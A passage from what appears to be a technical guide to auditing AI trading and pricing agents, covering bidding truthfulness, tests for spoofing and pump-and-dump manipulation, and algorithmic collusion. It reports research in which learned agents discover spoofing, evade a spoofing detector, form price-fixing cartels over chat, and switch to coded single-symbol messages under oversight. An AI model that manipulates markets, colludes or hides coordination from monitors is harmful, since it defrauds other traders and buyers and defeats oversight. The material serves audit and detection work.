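Most of the models above are old, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could follow the task but still made mistakes. The results show that a strategy-proof rule doesn't guarantee truthful bids, and that interfaces and wording can greatly affect how weaker models bid. They don't show that current models underbid in an ordinary second-price auction, and the available evidence suggests that capable models mostly don't.

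Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average absolute deviation across these four models was 3 cents with the standard description, so there was no room for improvement from the helpful explanations. Many of the models' plans included a formal argument that truthful bidding is optimal.

A single change in how the rule was worded made some of the models bid less truthfully. Under the new description, each bidder faces a "price to win", equal to the highest bid placed by anyone else, and pays that price if its own bid is higher. This is the same rule without any mention of a second-highest bid, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average deviation of $8.70. In 145 plans, most of them written under this description, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, although this was a second-price auction.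 With three bidders, that equilibrium is to bid two thirds of its value, which would lose it about 26% of its expected profit against truthful rivals. Gemini 2.5 Flash's deviation rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

The model probably matched the description to the wrong textbook problem. If so, a high score under the standard description may be weak evidence of how truthfully the agent will bid in an auction with unusual rules or documentation. The auditor should test the agent with the exact text it will see in deployment, and with several rewordings that leave the rule unchanged.

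Results from matching markets are similar. In these markets, people rank schools or jobs and a central procedure assigns places, so an agent is truthful if it submits its real ranking. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under deferred acceptance, a strategy-proof procedure widely used for school places, the agents submitted their real rankings much more often than people, who did so 45–55% of the time in an earlier experiment. But strategy-proofness did not reliably predict which procedures produced the most truthful rankings. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, did not always produce more truthful rankings than a variant of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof.

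Scoring rankings can miss mistakes. Zhu and colleagues replaced full rankings with a series of yes-or-no questions about individual schools, and the rankings reconstructed from the answers contained no errors. But when they checked each answer, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions. A student who accepts the first school offered reveals no ranking to compare, so the score recorded zero errors even when the answer was wrong.

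## Testing for market manipulation

An auditor testing for manipulation has to show that the agent's actions changed prices or other traders' behaviour, and that the agent's profit came from that change. A price rise after the agent's purchase is weak evidence of manipulation, because any large purchase tends to raise the price.

### How lawful orders form a manipulative sequence

A spoofer misleads other traders with orders it means to cancel. In a pump and dump, a trader raises the price of an asset it owns and then sells. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, uses "pump and dump" only for schemes that spread false or exaggerated claims about the asset, but research on trading algorithms also applies the term to a trader that raises the price just by buying.

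Each step in these schemes may be lawful by itself. In the spoofing study described earlier, Byrd gives two sequences of the same eight actions: a purchase, three bids just below the best bid, a sale and three cancellations.

- Buy, bid, bid, bid, sell, cancel, cancel, cancel.
- Bid, cancel, sell, bid, bid, buy, cancel, cancel.

In the first sequence, three bids make demand look strong while the agent sells, and the agent cancels them once it has sold. In the second, the agent has no bids standing when it sells, so its bids can't be supporting the price it gets. A rule that inspects orders one at a time, or just counts cancellations, would treat the two sequences alike.

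US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, which nobody can observe directly in a learned agent, so the tests below examine what the agent's orders do.

### Round trips

A trader that starts and ends with no holdings has made a round trip. If nobody can predict outside price moves, a round trip should not earn a profit on average merely because the trader's own trades move the price. Huberman and Stanzl turned this into a formal condition in 2004. Count purchases as positive and sales as negative. A market allows dynamic arbitrage if some series of trades satisfies

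v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T = 0 and expected cash at the end > 0

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a learning agent finds manipulative trades. In their model, buying v units permanently raises the price by 0.0001 × v^0.1 from the next step onward, and selling v units lowers it by the same amount. Each trade also executes at a price that is worse for the trader by 0.0003 × v per unit, which costs the trader 0.0003 × v² in total.

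Suppose an agent buys 0.1 units in each of 20 steps and sells all 2 units in step 21. Each purchase raises the price by 0.0000794. On average, the agent buys after 9.5 of these rises and sells after all 20, so it gains 10.5 rises per unit, or 0.00167 in total. The temporary costs are 0.00006 for the purchases and 0.0012 for the sale. That leaves an expected profit of about 0.0004.

| Units bought per step | Gain from moving the price | Temporary cost | Expected profit |
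|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 | +0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | +0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 | −0.0015 |
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.1260 | −0.105 |

Buying ten times as much per step moves the price only 26% further but multiplies the temporary cost by a hundred. This round trip loses money above about 0.137 units per step. Selling more gradually helps. With 18 steps of buying and three of selling, the best expected profit is about 0.0010, twice the best with a single sale.

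These profits exist because small trades move the price almost as much as large ones. If the permanent impact were proportional to the size of the trade, at 0.0001 × v, the expected cash from any round trip would be −0.00025 times the sum of the squared trades, which is never positive. An auditor whose simulator assumed proportional impact would pass every agent in this market. A simulator can also allow round-trip profits that don't exist in the real market, and an agent that collects them has only exploited a flaw in the simulator. Before testing any agent, the auditor should run a numerical optimiser on the test market to see what profits are available.

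Tsaknaki and colleagues used a deep reinforcement learning agent that saw only its holdings, the time and the price. After 500 practice episodes, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last, because the experiment required it to end with no holdings. They ran the trained agent 1,000 times at each of three levels of outside price noise, with standard deviations of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.0168 per step. It earned an average of 0.0005 at the two lower levels, and both results were statistically significant. At the highest level, its average profit was indistinguishable from zero. A rival method that was given the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from 500 orders lost money on average at every level. A firm's developers could therefore train an agent that profits from its own price impact without modelling that impact.

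The clear results come from markets several times calmer than the noisiest one, whose noise level the researchers derived from Microsoft's share price. Results at that level are unclear partly because the measurement is weak. Even round trips calculated from the true parameters, which serve as positive controls, showed no significant profit there in 1,000 runs. A test that misses these trades can't rule out manipulation by an agent.

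For the trade of 0.1 units per step at the highest noise level, profit per run has a standard deviation of about 0.09, more than 200 times the expected profit. It would take about 195,000 runs for the average profit to be two standard errors above zero. In a simulator, however, the auditor knows every outside price move, and can multiply each one by the agent's holdings at the time and subtract the total from the agent's profit. This leaves the profit due to the agent's own trades, and for a fixed series of trades a single run is enough to find it.

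The experiment is weaker evidence about what the agent learned. The formula for its reward added the value of purchases instead of subtracting it, which by itself favours buying first. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed that sign, the agent sold first. In this model, a round trip that buys first earns the same expected cash as its mirror image that sells first, so both are manipulative, but the direction of the trades does not show that the agent had learned where the profit came from.

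In other markets, the profit depends on how people or programs respond. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by mutation and selection, discovered a pump and dump by interacting with trend-following traders. Without those traders in the test market, there might well have been nobody to buy at the higher price.

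In spoofing, the orders that move the price never trade, so a round-trip test that uses only completed trades can show a profit but not its cause. Byrd cites earlier work in which a neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump and dump but not spoofing.

### Recognising a sequence of orders

To train a spoofing detector, Byrd recorded every trader's orders and cancellations in the simulated market described earlier, which had 1,010 background traders. A hand-written spoofer bought shares, placed bids slightly below the best bid and kept moving them to stay close to the market without trading. When other traders had raised the price, it sold its shares and cancelled the bids.

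Byrd split each trader's daily record into sequences of 20 actions, 2.6 million in total, of which about 3.2% came from the spoofer. He trained several neural networks to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the rest and tested them on the fifth of the data he had held back. The chosen network's only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. It missed one spoofing sequence out of about 17,000 and wrongly flagged 36 out of about 505,000 others.

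This near-perfect score is probably due largely to how easy the task was. Another of the networks did almost as well when given only the record of which actions were cancellations. The background traders included no dedicated market makers, who also cancel constantly. Every sequence from the spoofer counted as spoofing, whatever it contained, so the network may have learned to recognise this one program.

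Byrd then replaced the spoofer with Q-learning agents that received a reward for trading profits, less a small charge for each request to the exchange. One agent could only buy at the market price, sell or wait. Another could also place bids below the market price, move them and cancel them. This second agent learned to spoof, although its reward included no term for spoofing. The detector gave its sequences an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1.

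Byrd tried two ways to stop the agent from manipulating the market. One reduced the reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the detector's score, so that a profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. The other added each possible next action to the agent's recent history, scored the result, and made the agent less likely to choose high-scoring actions.

| Experimental agent | Detector score | Its daily profit | Average daily result of a fast trader |
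|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, honest | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written, spoofing | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner, no bids or cancellations | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner, unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner, reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner, adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The last column covers nine of the ten fast traders, excluding the one closest to the exchange. Both methods cut the detector's score by at least 90%, but also reduced the agent's profit by about two thirds. They also eliminated the unrestricted learner's rare but very large losses, which probably occurred when other traders accepted its fake bids.

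The manipulator's profit was much smaller than the harm it caused. The unrestricted learner made about $62,000 a day while the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million, nearly all of which went to the ordinary background traders. A surveillance system that ranks suspects by profit could give this agent a low priority.

The last two rows deserve more suspicion than Byrd gives them. Both corrected agents still earned about 40 times as much as the honest agent, and the fast traders still lost about 50 times as much as they did when trading alongside the honest agent. Byrd counts an agent as spoofing if the detector gives it a high score, but the same detector was also used to train these two agents. They may have found a legitimate way to profit from their extra freedom, or a form of manipulation that the detector missed. According to research summarised in *The Agentic Regulator* (2025),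 trading agents can learn to disguise spoofing as ordinary market making, so a low score from a known detector is weak evidence of honest trading.

Penalties also deterred manipulation in a more abstract model. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an agent moved step by step towards a target portfolio, at a cost of 1 per step. At one point, where nobody would sell it the contract it wanted, honest trading took four steps to reach the target and spoofing took two, so spoofing was among the best strategies. When a fine raised the cost of each manipulative action to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing less reliable did not have this effect, even when it worked only 10% of the time.

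The model assumes that spoofing improves prices and that every manipulative action incurs the fine. If a regulator caught only one in ten of these actions, the fine would have to be about ten times as large to have the same expected effect.

### Replaying the market without the suspect orders

A more direct test is to rerun the market without the suspicious orders. Suppose an agent owns 100 shares, and traders are bidding for 500 shares at $9.99 and offering 500 at $10.05. The agent adds bids for 2,000 shares at $9.98. A fast trader sees far more demand than supply and raises its bid to $10.03. The agent sells it 100 shares at that price, then cancels its bids, and the best bid falls back to $9.99.

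The auditor restores the market to the moment before the extra bids, deletes them, and reruns it with the same random draws. The fast trader now leaves its bid at $9.99, and the agent sells at that price. The extra bids therefore changed the fast trader's action, raised the price by 4 cents and earned the agent $4. If the auditor can't find all of these effects, the case is incomplete. For instance, if the price changes but no trader's behaviour does, that suggests an error in the replay.

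The auditor should also rerun the market unchanged, as in any deviation test, and then rerun it with a similar number of the agent's other cancelled orders deleted. If this deletion has the same effect as deleting the suspect orders, the effect isn't specific to the suspect orders.

The auditor also has to decide whether to let the agent respond to the change. Keeping its other trades fixed isolates the effect of the deleted orders. Letting it choose again shows how much it gains from being able to place such orders, because it may find another way to profit without them. Byrd's honest mode is closer to this second version.

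The same method works for manipulation through information. Byrd's 2025 study gave a deep reinforcement learning agent two outputs, one setting how many shares to trade and the other setting how positive or negative a sentiment to express about the stock. A small language model, Llama 3.2, turned the second output into a social media post. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, classified their sentiment with another language model, and bought or sold accordingly. The learning agent's reward was the change in the value of its portfolio. It received no instruction to influence anyone and no information about what its outputs meant.

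Byrd ran this market 180 times with the agent's posts switched off and 180 times with them on, using order records for eight stocks and an exchange-traded fund. With the posts on, the agent's average daily profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803, with gains in seven of the nine securities. The second trader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to move prices by controlling the mood of its posts.

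The dollar figures make this less convincing. The second trader's daily loss rose only from about $17.30 to $19.75, so its extra losses can account for less than 1% of the agent's extra $270. The rest would have to come from the replayed historical orders. Profits also varied widely between runs. If the runs are independent, the $270 difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance, although comparing profits for the same stock on the same day might give a more precise result.

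An auditor could test whether a trained agent's posts influence another trader by freezing the agent, replaying the market with only the sentiment of its posts changed, and checking whether the other trader buys or sells differently. Comparing profits alone does not show whether the posts changed that trader's decisions.

The study also shows the limits of replaying historical data. Most of the orders were recorded, and recorded traders submit the same orders whatever the agent does, so they cannot fall for a fake bid or begin to ignore a misleading account. To test for manipulation, the auditor needs simulated traders that react, and the result is only as reliable as the assumptions about how they react.

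### Bubbles that several agents create together

The cases so far involve a single manipulator. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study whether several informed traders can manipulate a market together without communicating. Their market also contains momentum traders, who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who have limited means to correct a wrong price.

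*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes informed traders that learn by reinforcement and have an added planning component, which anticipates how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. When an asset's true value rises, these traders buy so heavily that the price overshoots it. Momentum traders follow, and the informed traders then sell as the price returns to the true value. Simpler Q-learners, which only react to past outcomes, do not produce this pattern.

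Such a scheme is hard to sustain. Suppose the true value rises to $102, and purchases by the agents and the momentum traders push the price to $107. Each agent would now gain by selling before the others, and this incentive to abandon the plan to sell together is strongest when the bubble is largest. Punishment is also weak, because it is hard to penalise an agent for holding back if no large bubble forms. Dou reports that the planning agents nevertheless learned to coordinate, using rules triggered by price movements, and that they created bubbles when momentum trading was strong.

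Testing one agent at a time could miss this, because each agent's own purchases might move the price too little to make its round trip profitable, and removing its orders from a replay might leave most of the bubble in place. The auditor should therefore also treat the suspected agents as a single trader, adding up their trades and profits and removing their excess purchases together. The auditor can also rerun the market without momentum traders. If the profit came from them, it should mostly disappear. The simpler Q-learners can serve as a comparison group.

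Goldstein argues that results like these should carry over to real markets, since the agents do not know whether they are in an experiment. But the bubbles depend on strong momentum trading by other traders, so an auditor would have to establish how much of it there is in the market where the agents will operate.

### Market making and other false alarms

Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose one bids $9.99 and asks $10.01, and replaces both orders whenever the market moves by a cent. If the market moves 200 times in an hour, the market maker cancels about 400 orders and might complete only 20 trades. It cancels about 95% of its orders but misleads nobody, because anyone could have traded at its prices while the orders were open.

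Auditors can distinguish spoofing from market making better by checking which orders make money than by counting cancellations. A market maker profits when others accept the orders it displays, whereas a spoofer profits from a trade on the opposite side and loses if its displayed orders are accepted. The timing of cancellations also differs, since a market maker usually cancels because the price has moved, while a spoofer cancels because its real trade has gone through. Neither clue is conclusive, because a market maker that has accumulated too many shares may lower its prices to sell them, and its orders can then look as one-sided as a spoofer's for a while.

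Influence on other traders does not prove manipulation either. If the auditor deletes a market maker's orders in a replay, others will also trade differently, typically at worse prices. A spoofer differs from a market maker in that its victims do better without its orders.

The status of some other practices is unsettled. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues discuss pinging, in which a fast trader places orders and cancels them almost at once to find large orders that the exchange does not display. Like spoofing, pinging involves orders that the trader does not want filled, but regulators have not generally treated it as illegal. An auditor should decide before the test whether pinging counts as a violation.

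Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Byrd's detector wrongly flagged about 7 in 100,000 honest sequences. If one sequence in 10,000 were spoofing, a million sequences would include 100 real cases, and the detector would raise about 71 false alarms. Only 58% of its flags would then be correct, compared with 99.8% in Byrd's test. If the presence of market makers raised the false alarm rate to 1%, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for the same 100 cases.

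The auditor should therefore include market makers among the placebos and measure the false alarm rate on them separately. Deleting orders and rerunning the market takes much more work than scoring a sequence, so it makes sense to use the detector to choose which sequences to replay. It also makes sense to replay some unflagged sequences, since they may contain kinds of manipulation missing from the detector's training data.

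## Prices and profits as evidence of collusion

In several experiments, learned agents earned more than they would have under competition. The usual measure is the profit index, which is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly or cartel outcome. A high index means the agents' customers or trading partners are worse off than under competition, but it does not identify the cause, because agents can reach a high index by threatening each other, adding a fixed markup or learning badly.

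### Q-learning sellers

Later studies took the two-firm pricing game from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its two Q-learners weight next period's profit at 95% of this period's. In the main experiment, each agent picks a price at random in period t with probability e^(−0.000004t). This probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. A session ends once both agents' preferred prices in every situation have stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

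The index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues varied how fast the agents learned and how long they experimented. The two agents settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settled on constant but different prices, and in the rest their prices moved in cycles.

Conditions that usually hinder collusion lowered the index without bringing it near zero. It was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. With two firms, it was 0.76 when one had half the other's costs and 0.70 when demand was very unpredictable. It fell below 0.60 when a competitor entered and left at random.

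Calvano and colleagues call this collusion partly because the high prices mostly disappeared when threats of punishment could not work. When agents valued next period's profit at only 35% of this period's, the index was 0.16. Agents without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, scored only slightly above 0.12, which the grid of allowed prices can produce by itself. The agents also made few mistakes. In half of the sessions each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not playing a best response. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other usually retaliated, as the next section describes.

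A regulator may care less about how far a market is from a theoretical equilibrium than about whether algorithms make it worse than people would. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) ran the same market with human sellers and with self-learning algorithms. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

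### Language-model sellers and the wording of their prompts

Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach these prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models need far fewer. They put two GPT-4 agents in the same pricing game for 300 periods. Each agent saw its cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The prompt did not describe the demand formula or mention that the competitor was a program.

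Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first version then repeated the goal of maximising profit. The second encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. Prices and profits were above the competitive level under both prompts and clearly higher under the first, where profits were close to the monopoly level and some prices were above it. The extra sentence about sales gave the second group no new information, because agents with the first prompt gave the same answer when asked whether a lower price sells more. The results also held with noise, unequal demand, different algorithms competing and the newer GPT-5.2.

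To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues examined their written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then reset the sessions to early periods, replaced an agent's plans with one such sentence, erased its insights, and let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Erasing the insights could also have affected prices, but implanting sentences about undercutting lowered them, which suggests that the content mattered. The experiment shows that concern about price wars in an agent's plans can raise prices, but the sentences were too rare and the effect too small to show that this concern accounts for most of the increase.

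Automatic prompt revision can also produce a collusive prompt that the developer didn't write. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), one language model repeatedly revised the strategic guidance that two competing agents shared, and the agents found stable ways to collude tacitly. An auditor should therefore test the prompt the firm actually uses and retest it after every automatic revision.

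### Sellers who can send messages

The sellers in these pricing games could communicate only through prices, but Agrawal and colleagues let sellers send each other messages. Five GPT-4.1 sellers, each with a cost of $80, traded with five buyers who valued a unit at $100, over 30 rounds of a double auction. Each trader could trade one unit per round, so 150 trades were possible. Some sellers also received a message in which their chief executive threatened to decommission them if their margins were too low. Others learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their licence if they colluded.

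The last column of the table is a rough estimate, found by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit margin.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Implied number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
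| Messages, pressure and oversight | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could send messages asked for higher, more similar prices, and their written reasoning showed more coordination. But they appear to have earned less in total, because fewer buyers accepted. The 95% intervals with and without messages overlap for both price and profit, so neither difference is certain. If the estimates are about right, buyers lost more than sellers, as buyers' gains from trade fell from roughly $980 to $410.

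Oversight lowered the average price by about $4 when there was no pressure for profit, but made almost no difference under such pressure. If the overseer found clear collusion, it limited all messages to five characters. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow.

Agrawal and colleagues call prices above $90 supracompetitive, but $90 is only the midpoint of the $80 to $100 competitive range. The $96 average could therefore result from tough bargaining. Adding a sixth seller would fix this, because six units would then be on offer for five buyers and the competitive price would be $80. Any lasting price well above $80 would then need an explanation.

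Agents' messages can be better evidence of collusion than their prices. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although their only instruction was to maximise profit. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next cycle and promised no undercutting. An auditor who finds such a message does not need a profit index to establish that the agents tried to fix prices.

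### Informed traders

In financial markets, trading too little on private information is the equivalent of charging a high price. A trader who knows an asset is underpriced earns more per unit if others buy less of it, because their purchases raise the price.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends the Kyle market to study collusion. Several Q-learners know the asset's value and trade repeatedly, remembering only the previous period's value and price. Besides noise traders, the market includes investors who respond to the price but not to information about the asset's value. These investors can keep the price away from that value. In a wide range of conditions, the Q-learners earned more than they would have by competing with each other, but they did so in two different ways.

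The first kind of collusion depends on a price trigger. The traders cannot see each other's orders, but a trader who stops holding back and buys heavily will move the price. If the price strays too far from what restrained trading would produce, all of them trade aggressively for a while, which reduces everyone's profit. This only works when noise trading is low, since otherwise random orders would set off the trigger too often. It also requires that prices do not adjust too efficiently to the traders' orders, because if they did, the traders would earn little from their information.

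Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders cannot sustain collusion through price triggers when noise is high or prices are efficient. Under those conditions, the Q-learners did not learn such triggers but still earned high profits. They had stopped placing large orders because of a flaw in how they learn, which the paper calls over-pruning.

Profits alone look similar in the two cases, but they respond differently when the market changes.

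| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise trading | more collusion | less collusion |
| More weight on future profits | more collusion | little change |
| Who mainly loses | investors who ignore information | noise traders |

An auditor with a simulator can therefore learn something about the cause by changing the amount of noise and measuring profits again. The simple Kyle market described earlier has efficient prices, so price triggers should not work in it. This is consistent with Tran and Yu's finding that myopic traders scored even higher there than forward-looking ones.

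Dou and colleagues found that both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative. The simple Kyle market gives an idea of how large these effects are. In an example with two informed traders, a market depth of 1 and a market maker who adjusts to the traders' behaviour, the price accounts for 67% of the variance in the asset's value when the traders compete and 50% when they trade like a cartel. Under the cartel, each unit ordered moves the price by 0.50 instead of 0.471, so trading is about 6% more expensive by this measure. The traders' profits also rise by only about 6%, so an auditor who looked only at profits would underestimate how much less informative the price had become.

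### How noise makes an agent give up a good action

Over-pruning can occur even when a trader has no rivals. Suppose a trader chooses each day between a large order and a small one. The small order always earns $8. The large order earns $30 when noise traders move the price in its favour and loses $10 when they move it the other way. Each happens half the time, so the large order earns $10 on average and is the better choice.

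The trader is a Q-learner that maximises only today's profit. Its learning rate is 0.25, so each new estimate is three quarters of the old one plus a quarter of the latest profit. It starts with the correct estimates, $10 and $8.

1. The trader places the large order and loses $10. Its estimate for that order falls to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = $7.50.
2. The small order now looks better, so the trader switches to it and earns $8 every day.
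3. The trader updates only the estimate for the order it places, so the other estimate stays at $7.50. It never discovers that the large order is worth $10.

If the first large order had earned $30, the estimate would have risen to $15, which is also wrong, but the trader would have kept placing large orders and the results would have corrected the estimate. Bad luck stops the trader from collecting that evidence. Even after a lucky start, the trader will probably stop placing large orders before long, because three losses in a row always push the estimate below $8, and a run of three takes 14 trades on average to appear.

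Random experiments can undo the mistake. If the trader tries the large order again and gains $30, its estimate jumps from $7.50 to about $13. But these agents experiment less as training goes on, so they may never correct an estimate lowered by a late loss. Slower learning also helps. With a learning rate of 0.02, it would take six straight losses to bring the estimate from $10 to below $8.

This affects large orders most because their results vary most. Noise traders move the price by the same amount whatever the agent does, and a larger order multiplies the resulting gain or loss. The agent ends up behaving as if it were risk-averse, although nobody gave it that preference.

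With two such traders, the mistake becomes profitable. If both cut their orders to the cartel level in the Kyle market, and the market maker does not adjust, each earns an eighth more than in the Nash equilibrium. Either could earn another eighth by trading more, but each has wrongly learned that large orders do not pay. The Q-learning bidders in first-price auctions kept drifting back to low bids because they too relied on old estimates.

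### Are high prices a failure to learn?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that Calvano and colleagues' results do not show that Q-learners systematically learn to collude. Their first objection is that the index depends on which prices the agents are allowed to choose. Two agents that pick at random among the 15 prices each earn 0.280 per period, which gives an index of about 0.50 only because most of those prices lie above the Nash price. If the prices were spread evenly around the Nash price, the same agents would score about −0.44.

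The table compares several pairs of agents in the standard pricing game.

| Behaviour of both agents | Profit index | Do they respond to a price cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $1.51, the higher of the two Nash prices on the grid | 0.12 | no |
| Pick prices at random | 0.50 | no |
| Q-learning, main experiment | 0.85 | usually |
| Always add 81 cents to cost | 0.92 | no |
| Always charge the monopoly price | 1.00 | no |

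The two highest scores belong to agents that a rival could undercut without any punishment.

Den Boer and colleagues also studied a smaller version of the game, in which each agent chooses only between the Nash price and the monopoly price. This version has 256 possible pairs of strategies, so they could check every one. Two kinds of equilibrium involve a threat. In one, both agents charge the high price until one cuts its price, and then both charge the low price forever. In the other, each agent charges the high price if both charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. About 43% of 1,000 runs ended in one of these equilibria, but both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time. At least two fifths of the high pricing must have come from pairs that had not reached a collusive equilibrium.

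This result is good evidence that high prices can overstate collusion, but it doesn't show by how much with 15 prices. Den Boer and colleagues accept that many of those pairs may be genuinely collusive.

Their other objection is that no sensible firm would use these agents. If a firm values next period's profit at 95% of this period's, profits after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1% to the total, but the agents take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. A firm could also do better with another algorithm. With next period's profit valued at 99.99% of this period's, a firm facing a Q-learner scored 0.49 on an index of total discounted profit if it also used Q-learning, and 0.62 if it used the no-regret algorithm Exp3. The Q-learner's score fell to 0.26 when its opponent used Exp3. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the competitors must use the same algorithm,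 with the same settings, from the same moment, which suggests they would need an explicit agreement first.

The speed objection is weaker when firms train their agents in a simulator, although Calvano and colleagues found that the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 when trained agents met new partners, then recovered as they kept learning. The objection is also weaker for language models, since Fish and colleagues' agents needed only 300 periods. An auditor examining an agent already in use does not need to explain why a firm chose it.

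Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that Q-learners settled on high prices even when they had no memory or maximised only current profit, so threats of retaliation could not have kept prices high. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept this finding and call the outcome spurious collusion. They attribute it to the agents' initial profit estimates, which were far too high for every price. Such an agent tries a price, earns less than it estimated, and switches to another until its estimates match what it earns. It may then never return to a price that did badly while its rival was still experimenting.

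To test this explanation, Calvano and colleagues had two firms sell identical products, which cost 1 to make, to buyers willing to pay up to 2. Firms chose prices from a fixed grid, and the competitive price was the lowest one above cost, about 1.07. Agents without memory that started with high estimates settled far above this price. Those that started with neutral estimates and experimented at random almost always settled at 1.07, and never more than one step higher. When agents had a memory and cared enough about the future, those that experimented at random earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished each other's price cuts.

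The reply shows that spurious collusion can be avoided in this game. It leaves den Boer and colleagues' objections largely unanswered. It also does not rule out over-pruning, because it used a market without noise. An auditor who can retrain the agent should try neutral starting estimates and more random experimentation. If the high prices disappear, the original training probably caused them.

### The dispute over the word collusion

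Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". Brown argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract.

Economists often use the word "collusion" without requiring an agreement, but their definitions differ, so the same behaviour can count as collusion in one paper and not in another. Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to.

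| Behaviour | Outcome is enough | Threat required | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers keep prices high by retaliating against cuts | yes | yes | no |
| Traders avoid large orders because of over-pruning | yes | no | no |
| Sellers agree on high prices in messages and keep to them | yes | only if they punish cheating | yes |

Brown has a point about the second row, where each trader is simply making a mistake. But changing the name would not make prices more informative or recover the noise traders' losses. An audit report can avoid much of this argument by separately stating how far profits exceed the competitive level, whether rivals respond to a deviation, and whether the agents exchanged messages about prices.

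### What a high index can settle

With reliable costs and demand, an auditor can turn high prices into an estimate of harm. In the standard pricing game, the buyers' surplus per potential customer when both firms charge p is

0.25 × ln(1 + 2e^((2 − p)/0.25))

Consumer surplus per potential customer is $0.715 per period at the Nash price of $1.47 and $0.416 at the opening example's $1.81, a loss of about 30 cents. The two firms together gain 21 cents of this, and the other 9 cents is lost because some customers stop buying. These losses are the same whether the agents hold the price at $1.81 by threatening each other or just add 81 cents to cost.

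A high index is also a reason to test further, especially when a placebo scores much lower in the same market. In the pricing game, forward-looking Q-learners scored 0.85 and short-sighted ones 0.16, so a forced deviation is worth running. If the placebo scores as high or higher, as in Tran and Yu's Kyle market, the auditor should first look for a learning problem. A low index does not rule out attempted collusion, because the attempt can fail. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, sellers coordinated more when they could send messages but apparently earned less.

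The cause matters most when someone has to fix the agent. A lower learning rate should reduce over-pruning, because a few unlucky trades then have less influence. But in Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, the index tended to be highest when agents learned slowly and experimented for a long time, so the same change could make those sellers collude more.

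## Testing whether collusion is enforced by forcing a deviation

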